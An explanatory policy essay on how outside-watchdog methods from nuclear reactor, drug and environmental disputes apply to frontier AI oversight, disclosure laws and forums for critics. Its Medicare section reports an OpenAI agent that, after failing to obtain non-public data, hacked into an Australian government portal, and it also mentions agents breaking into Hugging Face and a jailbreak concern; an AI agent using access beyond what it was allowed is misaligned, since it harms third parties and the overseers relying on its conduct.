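# Where outside-watchdog precedents break down for frontier AI

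## What outside watchdogs did, and what their methods required

Outside watchdogs are people or groups that scrutinise an industry without working for it or holding official power over it. Since the 1960s, scientists, lawyers and campaigners in this position have changed how the United States deals with nuclear reactors, tobacco, pesticides and prescription drugs. Many people now worry that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do serious harm. They can press the developers from outside with the methods earlier critics used to make firms and governments act, such as lawsuits, licensing hearings and scientific reports. Or they can build such systems themselves, on the view that only builders have enough knowledge and standing to influence what happens. The choice depends a good deal on why outside pressure worked in other industries, and on whether the same reasons hold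 for AI.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a mathematical function with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a model, engineers run a program that has it predict what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text, code and images (the training data), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They then train it further on set tasks and human judgements. Nobody programs the model's behaviour line by line, so even its makers learn what it can do largely by testing it. Whoever holds the weights can run, study and alter the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on computers they control and sell access to the model's answers. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Few companies train frontier models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI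 in the United States, and several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Emergency cooling in US reactors

The critics in the reactor-cooling dispute of the early 1970s had never built a reactor. In spring 1971 Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, read a notice that gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim nuclear plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hours before the deadline, UCS petitioned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and licensed nuclear power. The fullest account of what followed is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter from the mid-1970s that Princeton University later put online. It is sympathetic to the critics.

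The dispute concerned the emergency core cooling system. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so emergency water has to reach the core within about a minute. In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated core nine inches long (a power reactor's is 144 inches). Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975, tried to keep the result quiet, failed, and hastily issued interim safety criteria in June 1971, according to the NRC's history of the period.

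Ford and two physicists, Henry Kendall of MIT and James MacKenzie, checked the criteria using AEC technical reports and, later, internal memos. Kendall later admitted that he had started out unsure how the two main types of commercial reactor differed. But the physics was familiar, and one weak assumption was enough to undermine the AEC's case. In its computer models, the AEC assumed that the core would keep its shape, whereas in tests at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen and ruptured hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak temperature. Kendall calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 percent of the rods could help block the coolant channels. A laboratory official confirmed that he was using the data properly.

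The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. Ford and a lawyer, Myron Cherry, cross-examined its witnesses for a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, and UCS served as the coalition's technical arm (Ford and Kendall, 1974, *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*). An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of twenty-eight colleagues who shared his doubts. According to the NRC's short history, the hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and led to "small but important revisions" in the criteria. Kendall had called the changes largely cosmetic when the AEC's staff proposed them. The final rule came in December 1973, more than two and a half years after Ford read the notice. By then Pilgrim was running, and in autumn 1972 the AEC had told its licensing boards to leave the cooling question aside and go ahead with seventeen new plants. The agency itself changed more than the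 criteria did. In 1973 it took reactor safety research away from Milton Shaw, its head of reactor development, and in 1974 Congress split it in two.

### The conditions behind the method

The critics' achievements depended on eight conditions: records, a forum, access to the thing itself, enough resources to check the work, time, a harm they could show, an opponent whose denials they could disprove, and freedom to publish. Other campaigns relied on these in different proportions, including those that used a reanalysis of trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, tobacco companies' internal documents, lawsuits over the pesticide DDT, or the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The reactor critics had several of the eight only in part.

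The intervenors (the outside parties to the hearing) had to gather their documents piecemeal. The civilian reactor programme was unclassified, so an MIT physicist visiting Oak Ridge could pick up reports at Ford's request. The AEC refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses, a right that parties to local licensing hearings had always had. It released most of the internal memos they wanted only after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Other papers arrived by post in unmarked envelopes. In one of the released memos, written weeks before the interim criteria came out, two members of the regulatory staff warned that the computer models could not provide a clear basis for licensing.

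The forum existed because a nuclear plant needed a licence, and the law let people whose interests the plant might affect demand a hearing before it could operate. But of the thirty-one safety objections UCS brought to the Pilgrim hearing, the licensing board rejected seventeen and heard evidence on only one, according to Judge McGowan's appeal court opinion in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974). Three more did not proceed. The board treated the remaining ten as challenges to AEC rules and ruled them moot once the AEC had announced the national hearings. At the national hearings, the board consisted of AEC employees, and the AEC's commissioners made the final decision.

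The critics never ran a cooling test themselves. Instead, they visited Oak Ridge, the Idaho test station and a contractor in Ohio, where scientists were willing to discuss their own work. With that help, a small team could check a calculation for far less than it cost to build a reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* puts Kendall and Ford's spending at $200,000, a substantial part of which they raised themselves, at a time when utilities were investing tens of billions of dollars in reactors. The critics also had some time. Boston Edison applied to build Pilgrim in 1967 and received its operating licence five years later. A cooling system, once built, did not change much while outsiders studied it, although licensing eventually moved faster than they could.

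No commercial reactor had suffered the accident the critics feared, so they had no disaster to cite as evidence. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the coolant, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* repeats these figures. UCS scaled a version of this analysis up to newer, larger reactors and concluded that lethal effects could reach 75 miles downwind. Its experimental evidence was a failed test on a small model with one coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four.

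UCS was right that the AEC lacked experimental proof that the cooling would work, but that evidence gave less support to the stronger claim in UCS's July 1971 report that the systems were "likely to fail". According to the NRC's detailed history, the open issues eventually proved resolvable with time, money and effort. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an unsigned web history and so a weak source, adds that larger experiments from 1978 onwards showed that the post-hearing rules were conservative.

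The AEC's denials were specific enough to test. Shaw testified that no important experimental data were missing and that he had written his testimony himself, but then could not name the documents he had relied on. The manager of the safety programme in Idaho testified that Shaw's division had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. When Shaw was asked the next day whether this was censorship, he more or less accepted the word.

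UCS didn't need permission to publish, and two national television networks covered its first report on the evening it came out. According to the NRC's detailed history, the report contained no new information (the *Washington Post* had already put the tests on its front page) but presented the problem in terms the news media could easily grasp. Critics of nuclear weapons policy had a harder time. *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser's chapter on precedents for governing AI, describes how officials after the Second World War used classification to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the relevant information.

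This freedom is directly relevant to whether people must build a technology to have a say in it. Kendall told the hearing that the Oak Ridge engineers knew far more about emergency cooling than he did, and that his advantage was being able to speak freely. The insiders had good reason to be cautious, because in January 1972 the AEC moved one of the two people who wrote the warning memo out of his job and into an advisory post. Expertise inside the industry did not give the experts influence over the criteria, but the outsiders could not have achieved much without them.

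### The argument from precedent

To cite a case like this one as a guide to AI is to make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The method worked in the earlier case.
2. It worked because some condition, C, held there.
3. C holds for frontier AI.
4. So the method will work for frontier AI.

UCS got the experts' doubts onto the public record, but it did not get the moratorium on new operating licences that its first report had called for. The case is therefore better evidence that outside critics can get AI developers to disclose test results than that they can stop a model's release.

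The claim about causes is harder to establish, because a single episode can have several possible causes and the people who recount it favour some over others. According to the Princeton chapter, the AEC called the national hearings because the licensing board for another reactor, Indian Point 2, had expressed doubts about the interim criteria in December 1971, after Ford had questioned witnesses there. But McGowan dates the AEC's announcement to 26 November, so the December ruling cannot have prompted it, although the objections already accumulating in local hearings may have. The break-up of the AEC also has several possible causes. Critics had long attacked its double role as promoter and regulator, but the NRC's short history also mentions the energy crisis of 1973–1974 and President Nixon's wish for an agency that would license plants faster.

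Whether each condition in C holds for AI is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between conditions. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because C may have been enough for reactors only because something else, which nobody listed, was also in place.

The absence of a condition for AI shows that a watchdog method will fail only if the method depended on that condition in the original case and nothing can replace it. At the national hearings, for example, the intervenors lacked subpoena power, but leaks and a threatened lawsuit made up for much of it. They also made headway without an observed disaster, so the absence of an AI disaster does not by itself distinguish the two cases.

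The lack of an independent decision-maker did more damage. The AEC judged its own criteria, no other body stepped in, and the plants kept running. The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed Pilgrim's licence in 1974. A year later, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975), it upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power output in the dispute over the cooling criteria.

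Another reason for care with precedents is that writers choose them partly to suit the policy they favour. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that anyone who picks an analogy for AI also takes a side on who should control the technology. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons favours arms control and a small circle of cleared experts. Comparing it to electricity favours light regulation and investment in infrastructure, and comparing it to social media favours rules on content. The essay draws instead on the regulation of toxic chemicals and radiation, and concludes from it, among other things, that public interest groups should invest in methods for measuring harm.

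Developers also cite such precedents. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, points out that President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for that agency was partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks, and that creating regulation is also a way to claim leadership in a field.

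The reactor story has its own slant, because the Princeton chapter presents Kendall and Ford as pioneers of public interest science and was written in the hope that others will follow them. Any collection of famous campaigns by outsiders will also tend to favor the successful ones, since critics who had similar advantages and lost are easier to forget. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several precedents at once, arguing that the points where a comparison fails can also help clarify the realistic options.

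## Public records: what outsiders can read about frontier models

The reactor critics built much of their case from the Atomic Energy Commission's own papers. An agency that licenses a product collects the applicant's test data, correspondence with the firm, and memos in which the agency's own staff raise objections. In the United States, anyone can request such papers under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The Act applies only to federal agencies, so outsiders can use it to request a firm's test results only once an agency has them. Even then, the agency may withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and some of its internal deliberations.

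Drug regulators hold especially large files. A company that wants to sell a new drug often submits tens of thousands of pages on its clinical trials, more than regulators can scrutinise, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. The article credits the Act with helping to protect patients, and gives the diabetes drug muraglitazar as an example. In 2005 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended approving it. Independent researchers then analysed the trial data the company had submitted and found that the drug was harmful, and it never reached the market.

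### The Avandia reanalysis

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, knew the muraglitazar story when he became suspicious of a related drug, rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. In several trials, patients on rosiglitazone had more heart trouble than patients on a placebo. In a published conversation, *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology*, he recalls searching the internet with his statistician, Kathy Wolski, and finding a website where GSK had posted its trial results, which he calls "a treasure". The site existed because New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had sued GSK for failing to publish negative trials of an antidepressant, and the settlement required the company to disclose the results of all its trials.

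For *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007), Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and used 42. They found 35 of these on GSK's register, and 26 of the 35 had never appeared in a journal. Five more came from GSK's original application to the FDA, and the register summarised those too. The other two were large, recently published trials.

Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each of the 42 trials and then pooled the comparisons. The odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with rosiglitazone (an odds ratio of 1.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98). This method required separate results for every trial, and a single company-wide total would have hidden the increase. Added together, the trials had 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 percent) and 72 among 12,283 patients in the comparison groups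 (0.59 percent), which makes the drug look slightly safer. Those totals are misleading because the trials differed in how often heart attacks occurred and in how they divided patients between the groups; one of the two large trials had twice as many patients on comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone.

*Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this drug class, recounts that an FDA advisory board voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the drug raised cardiac risk. The finding remains disputed. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks is not statistically significant under some other statistical methods. A long-term trial that reported in 2009 found no increase, and an independent re-evaluation requested by the FDA confirmed that result, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. Part of the uncertainty came from the register,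 which held only summary counts. Without records for individual patients, Nissen and Wolski could not tell when a heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died. They asked GSK to give its source data to an outside academic centre.

Most of the data came from a settlement that a state official had imposed, not from a freedom-of-information request. The case therefore supports the claim that outsiders can find what a company has missed or kept quiet if someone with legal power makes the company publish results it did not select.

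### What frontier developers publish and what they file

Developers don't need a US agency's approval to release a frontier model, so no agency builds a licensing file on one. Developers write most of the available documents. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In a safety framework, the developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining danger from their models is acceptable.

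Two states have made parts of this practice law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main duties in both laws fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

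| Document | Law | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments (a system card can serve) | SB 53, RAISE Act | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | SB 53, RAISE Act | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | SB 53, RAISE Act | State officials; the public gets anonymised annual totals |
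| Statement of ownership and contacts | RAISE Act | State officials; the public gets a list of the developers that have filed |
| Summary of the content used for training | EU AI Act | Anyone |
| Technical documentation, including test results | EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |

Both states let a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves material that a court might later order it to hand over. The developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and neither law gives outsiders a procedure for challenging that decision.

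Confidential filings are harder to obtain. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, reasoning that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's records law, even after officials pass a report to another agency. Because these exemptions cover whole categories of documents regardless of their content, threatening a records lawsuit, which worked on the AEC, would not get an outsider these filings. But neither exemption mentions letters between officials and a developer about a published framework, so a request for those might succeed if no ordinary exemption applied.

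Only the state attorney general can sue over violations of these disclosure duties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An outsider who finds a false statement by a developer can publish the evidence and take it to the attorney general, but cannot enforce the rule.

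Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train a model, which mainly helps copyright holders and people studying the data. The test results, which Nissen would have wanted, belong to the technical documentation. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand this documentation but must keep it confidential. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Europeans can request documents from the Commission under a general access law, but the Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests and no overriding public interest requires disclosure.

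### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measurement of disclosure. It scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering whether the company discloses a piece of information about its main model. Thirty-four indicators concern the inputs (data, computing power, labour), thirty the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards) and thirty-six its distribution, use and effects. A company that discloses a lot can score high even if its model is unsafe.

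The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in a middle group, along with Amazon, that averaged 36. Meta lost 29 points in a year and OpenAI lost 14. Some of the overall fall may reflect a harder test, because the 2025 index replaced many indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

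Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about their tests for dangerous abilities, the part of a system card that a safety watchdog most needs, but Wan and colleagues found that they often described their methods in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

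### The Medicare portal intrusion

An incident in Australia shows how slowly information can come out when the developer holds the only record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents in chronological order.

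- 19 June: The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
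- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office learned of the breach.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York.
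- 23 November: The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request.

The public found out 97 days after the event. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach for the first 54 of those days, and a reporting law cannot make a company disclose what it doesn't know. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email the Australian government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now thought it better to give notice early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. On 16 September, between the email and the public announcement, OpenAI published reports on six incidents. The Medicare breach did not appear to be among them, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* pointed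 out. OpenAI's reporting policy puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track.

The government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. But the government's involvement also created the public record, because a senator could ask for the correspondence once OpenAI's email had reached an agency. Outsiders can now follow the official response almost hour by hour, though they depend largely on OpenAI's account for everything that happened before 10 September. Australian systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have become known without the company's email.

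OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Because the harm was small, the California and New York laws would probably not have required a report. Both define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in losses). They also count a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the breach had qualified, California's deadline would have been 15 days from discovery and New York's 72 hours, but the report would have been exempt from public disclosure. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related security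 incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### Whistleblowers, leaks and stock-market filings

When official files are closed, outsiders can turn to employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

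The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while training a model has to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or campaigners. The public will receive only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions, which leaves New York employees with the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, can protect even someone who goes public, if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

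Leaks can reach outsiders without any of these channels. For example, the broadcaster ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia. But a leak requires an insider willing to take the risk, and it usually gives only part of the story. The reactor critics could check leaked papers against published technical reports and question the agency's witnesses about them under oath. Someone who receives a leaked internal test result from an AI developer will often have only the system card to compare it with.

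Stock-market filings are more regular. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed in the United States and must describe in their annual reports the risks that matter to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in December 2025, when Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) called them the most valuable in history. A company that wants to list must file a registration statement disclosing its audited accounts, important contracts, lawsuits and risks. It can submit drafts confidentially, but must publish the filing at least fifteen days before it starts marketing the shares. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so the company has a reason to be careful. The filing would be a good source on a developer's spending and its dependence on particular suppliers, but a poor one on model safety, because the legal test is whether a fact matters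 to investors. A break-in that cost the company as little as the Medicare one could easily fail that test.

New York will require private developers to name everyone who owns five percent or more of the company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) requires the state office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but does not make clear whether the owners' names will appear.

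### Are AI developers more open than earlier industries?

AI developers publish a lot by historical standards. Tobacco companies kept their research on nicotine and cancer private for decades, until leaks and lawsuits exposed it in the 1990s, and makers of PFAS, or "forever chemicals", did much the same with toxicity studies. GSK set up its clinical trial register under a legal settlement. But the California and New York legislatures found that the major AI developers routinely published safety frameworks before any law required it. OpenAI told one victim, which hadn't noticed, that an OpenAI agent had broken into its systems. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more, as Information Age reported.

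These disclosures show that AI developers are less secretive than cigarette makers were, but they give less assurance that outsiders can check what the developers publish. The California and New York legislatures both found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient, and the falling index scores suggest that companies can disclose less whenever they like. The Avandia result came largely from trials that GSK had not published in any journal. To do the same for an AI model, an outsider would need the results of every safety test the developer ran, including those missing from the system card, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only summaries.

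## Without a licence to contest: where critics can be heard

Outsiders can question a published test summary, but only someone with power over the developer can insist on an answer. In the reactor dispute, the AEC had that power because no utility could build or run a nuclear plant without its permission.

A licensing requirement keeps the plant idle until the agency decides whether to approve it, so critics know which decision to fight and roughly when. The applicant has to show that the plant is safe enough, so critics can win by finding a gap in its proof. UCS made headway by challenging one weak assumption about fuel rods, without having to prove that the emergency cooling would fail. Critics could also join the case as parties and question witnesses under oath. The agency then had to give reasons, and a party that lost could ask a federal court to review them.

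Texas sent comments to the NRC, the AEC's successor, on a proposed storage site for spent nuclear fuel but did not join the licensing proceeding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that Texas could not sue because only parties to the NRC's licensing proceedings can seek court review of its licensing decisions.

### Calvert Cliffs

The best example of what a licence adds is the Calvert Cliffs case, which had little to do with reactor accidents. Baltimore Gas and Electric was building a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, when the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took full effect in January 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. A citizens' committee argued that the AEC's rules for doing so were unlawful. The record of the D.C. Circuit case, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy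 Commission* (1971), lists Myron Cherry among the committee's lawyers. He later cross-examined the AEC's witnesses on emergency cooling.

Under the AEC's rules, its staff collected information on environmental effects, but a licensing board could ignore this information unless a party raised the subject. In hearings that the AEC had announced before March 1971, parties could not raise any effects other than radiation. If another agency certified that a plant met a standard, such as one for water quality, the board had to accept that. For plants already under construction, the AEC put off the environmental review until the utility applied to operate them.

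The court rejected all four rules on 23 July 1971. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" while others argued. The agency itself had to consider the environment at every stage and weigh each plant's benefits against its costs.

Because the court struck down the AEC's rules rather than one licence, its decision reached well beyond Maryland. The AEC now had to examine the environmental effects of every plant for which a utility wanted a construction permit or operating licence, according to the magazine Resources at the time. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) called the ruling an implicit warning to all other federal agencies.

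It is less clear how much the ruling delayed the industry. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* says the AEC stopped licensing all nuclear plants for eighteen months, which can't be literally true because Pilgrim received its operating licence in 1972. The ruling did not automatically stop construction either. In April 1972 the same court rejected as premature a request to halt work on another plant until its review was complete, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972). NEPA governs only how an agency decides, so the AEC could still license Calvert Cliffs, and it licensed the first reactor there in 1974.

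Critics would find the same argument harder to win today, because in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. NEPA applies to federal decisions, and the committee had one to challenge because every reactor needed a federal licence. Critics of frontier AI face a more basic obstacle, because a court has no decision to send back if a company can release a product without anyone's approval.

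### Does any US body have to approve a frontier model?

As of the start of December 2026, no US body has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it. The main federal policy is President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The scheme covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which ones qualify. Section 3 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, and section 5 rules out any right enforceable in court. An outside critic therefore has no hearing to join, no public file to read and no decision to appeal.

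Mandatory rules would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted. Several bills would create them:

- **American AI Security Act.** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced this bill on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA a model, along with information about its training and safety tests, for 30 days before release, which the agency could extend to 60. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill was in committee when MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* described it.
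- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Under Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest AI systems after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was also in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- **A Senate draft.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

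Lau, Frame and colleagues describe a Congress preparing investigations and rewriting AI bills, but report no new licensing law (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

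The government has nevertheless taken a released model off the market. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the action disproportionate. On 30 June the department wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence.

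For those 18 days the United States in effect had a licence requirement for two models, but critics had no way to take part. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concern behind the order, a possible jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Cyber Security News (2026). The newsletter aicentral reported in *Grounded* that the order gave no specific details of the risk. The export-control statute exempts such orders from most court review and from the usual requirements for public notice and hearings. Officials could therefore act within days, but outsiders could not support the order with evidence, test the reasons for it, or have a say in when it ended.

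The Gottheimer bill has a similar weakness for critics. It would create a decision before release but give it to an intelligence agency. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Nothing in MeriTalk's description of the bill suggests that outsiders could take part in the government review.

### The forums that exist

Critics do have other places to go. The table compares them with a reactor hearing of the early 1970s.

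| Forum | Who may enter | What it can demand | Must it answer critics? | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing hearing | People whose interests the plant might affect | Evidence and sworn testimony | Yes, with reasons that a court can review | Conditions on a licence, or refusal |
| US congressional committee | Witnesses it invites | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | No | Nothing beyond its own demands; it can propose laws |
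| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Anyone can write in; the committee picks witnesses | Documents and testimony, but it can't enforce a summons abroad | By convention, the government responds to its report | Nothing beyond its own demands; it can recommend laws |
| New York City Council | Anyone can sign up to speak | Documents and testimony on city matters | No | Nothing directly; the council can pass local laws |
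| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone can complain, but only the agency and the company take part | Documents and sworn testimony | No | An end to unfair or deceptive practices |
| EU AI Office | Firms that build on a model can complain; a scientific panel can send alerts | Documents and access to the model | It need not act on an alert | Fixes, restrictions or withdrawal from the EU market; fines |
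| Local data-centre and power-plant permits | Usually any resident | The application and supporting studies | Often, on land use or pollution | Conditions on the building, or refusal |

#### Legislative hearings

Legislatures are good at obtaining admissions and documents, and Australia's parliament got both after the Medicare intrusion. In October 2026 the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed employees of AI companies. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

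A congressional committee can demand far more than an outsider can through a records request. Lying to Congress is a crime, and a committee can publish the documents it obtains. After the midterm elections, Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would need "to plant new forests" for its subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An outsider with a specific question about a missing test result could give it to a sympathetic member of Congress, who could put it to a witness under oath.

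But the outsider depends on that member staying interested and in power. In April 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal company documents that came out over the following months badly undermined their denial. Then the Democrats lost the House in November, and the subcommittee's new leaders dropped the investigation. A licensing board, by contrast, has to finish the case before it even if none of its members like the objectors.

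#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to a national regulator of how US developers treat the public. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, which could include a misleading safety claim in a system card or an advertisement.

Anyone can send the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a complaint, but the agency doesn't have to respond, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked the FTC to halt new commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that year but ordered no halt.

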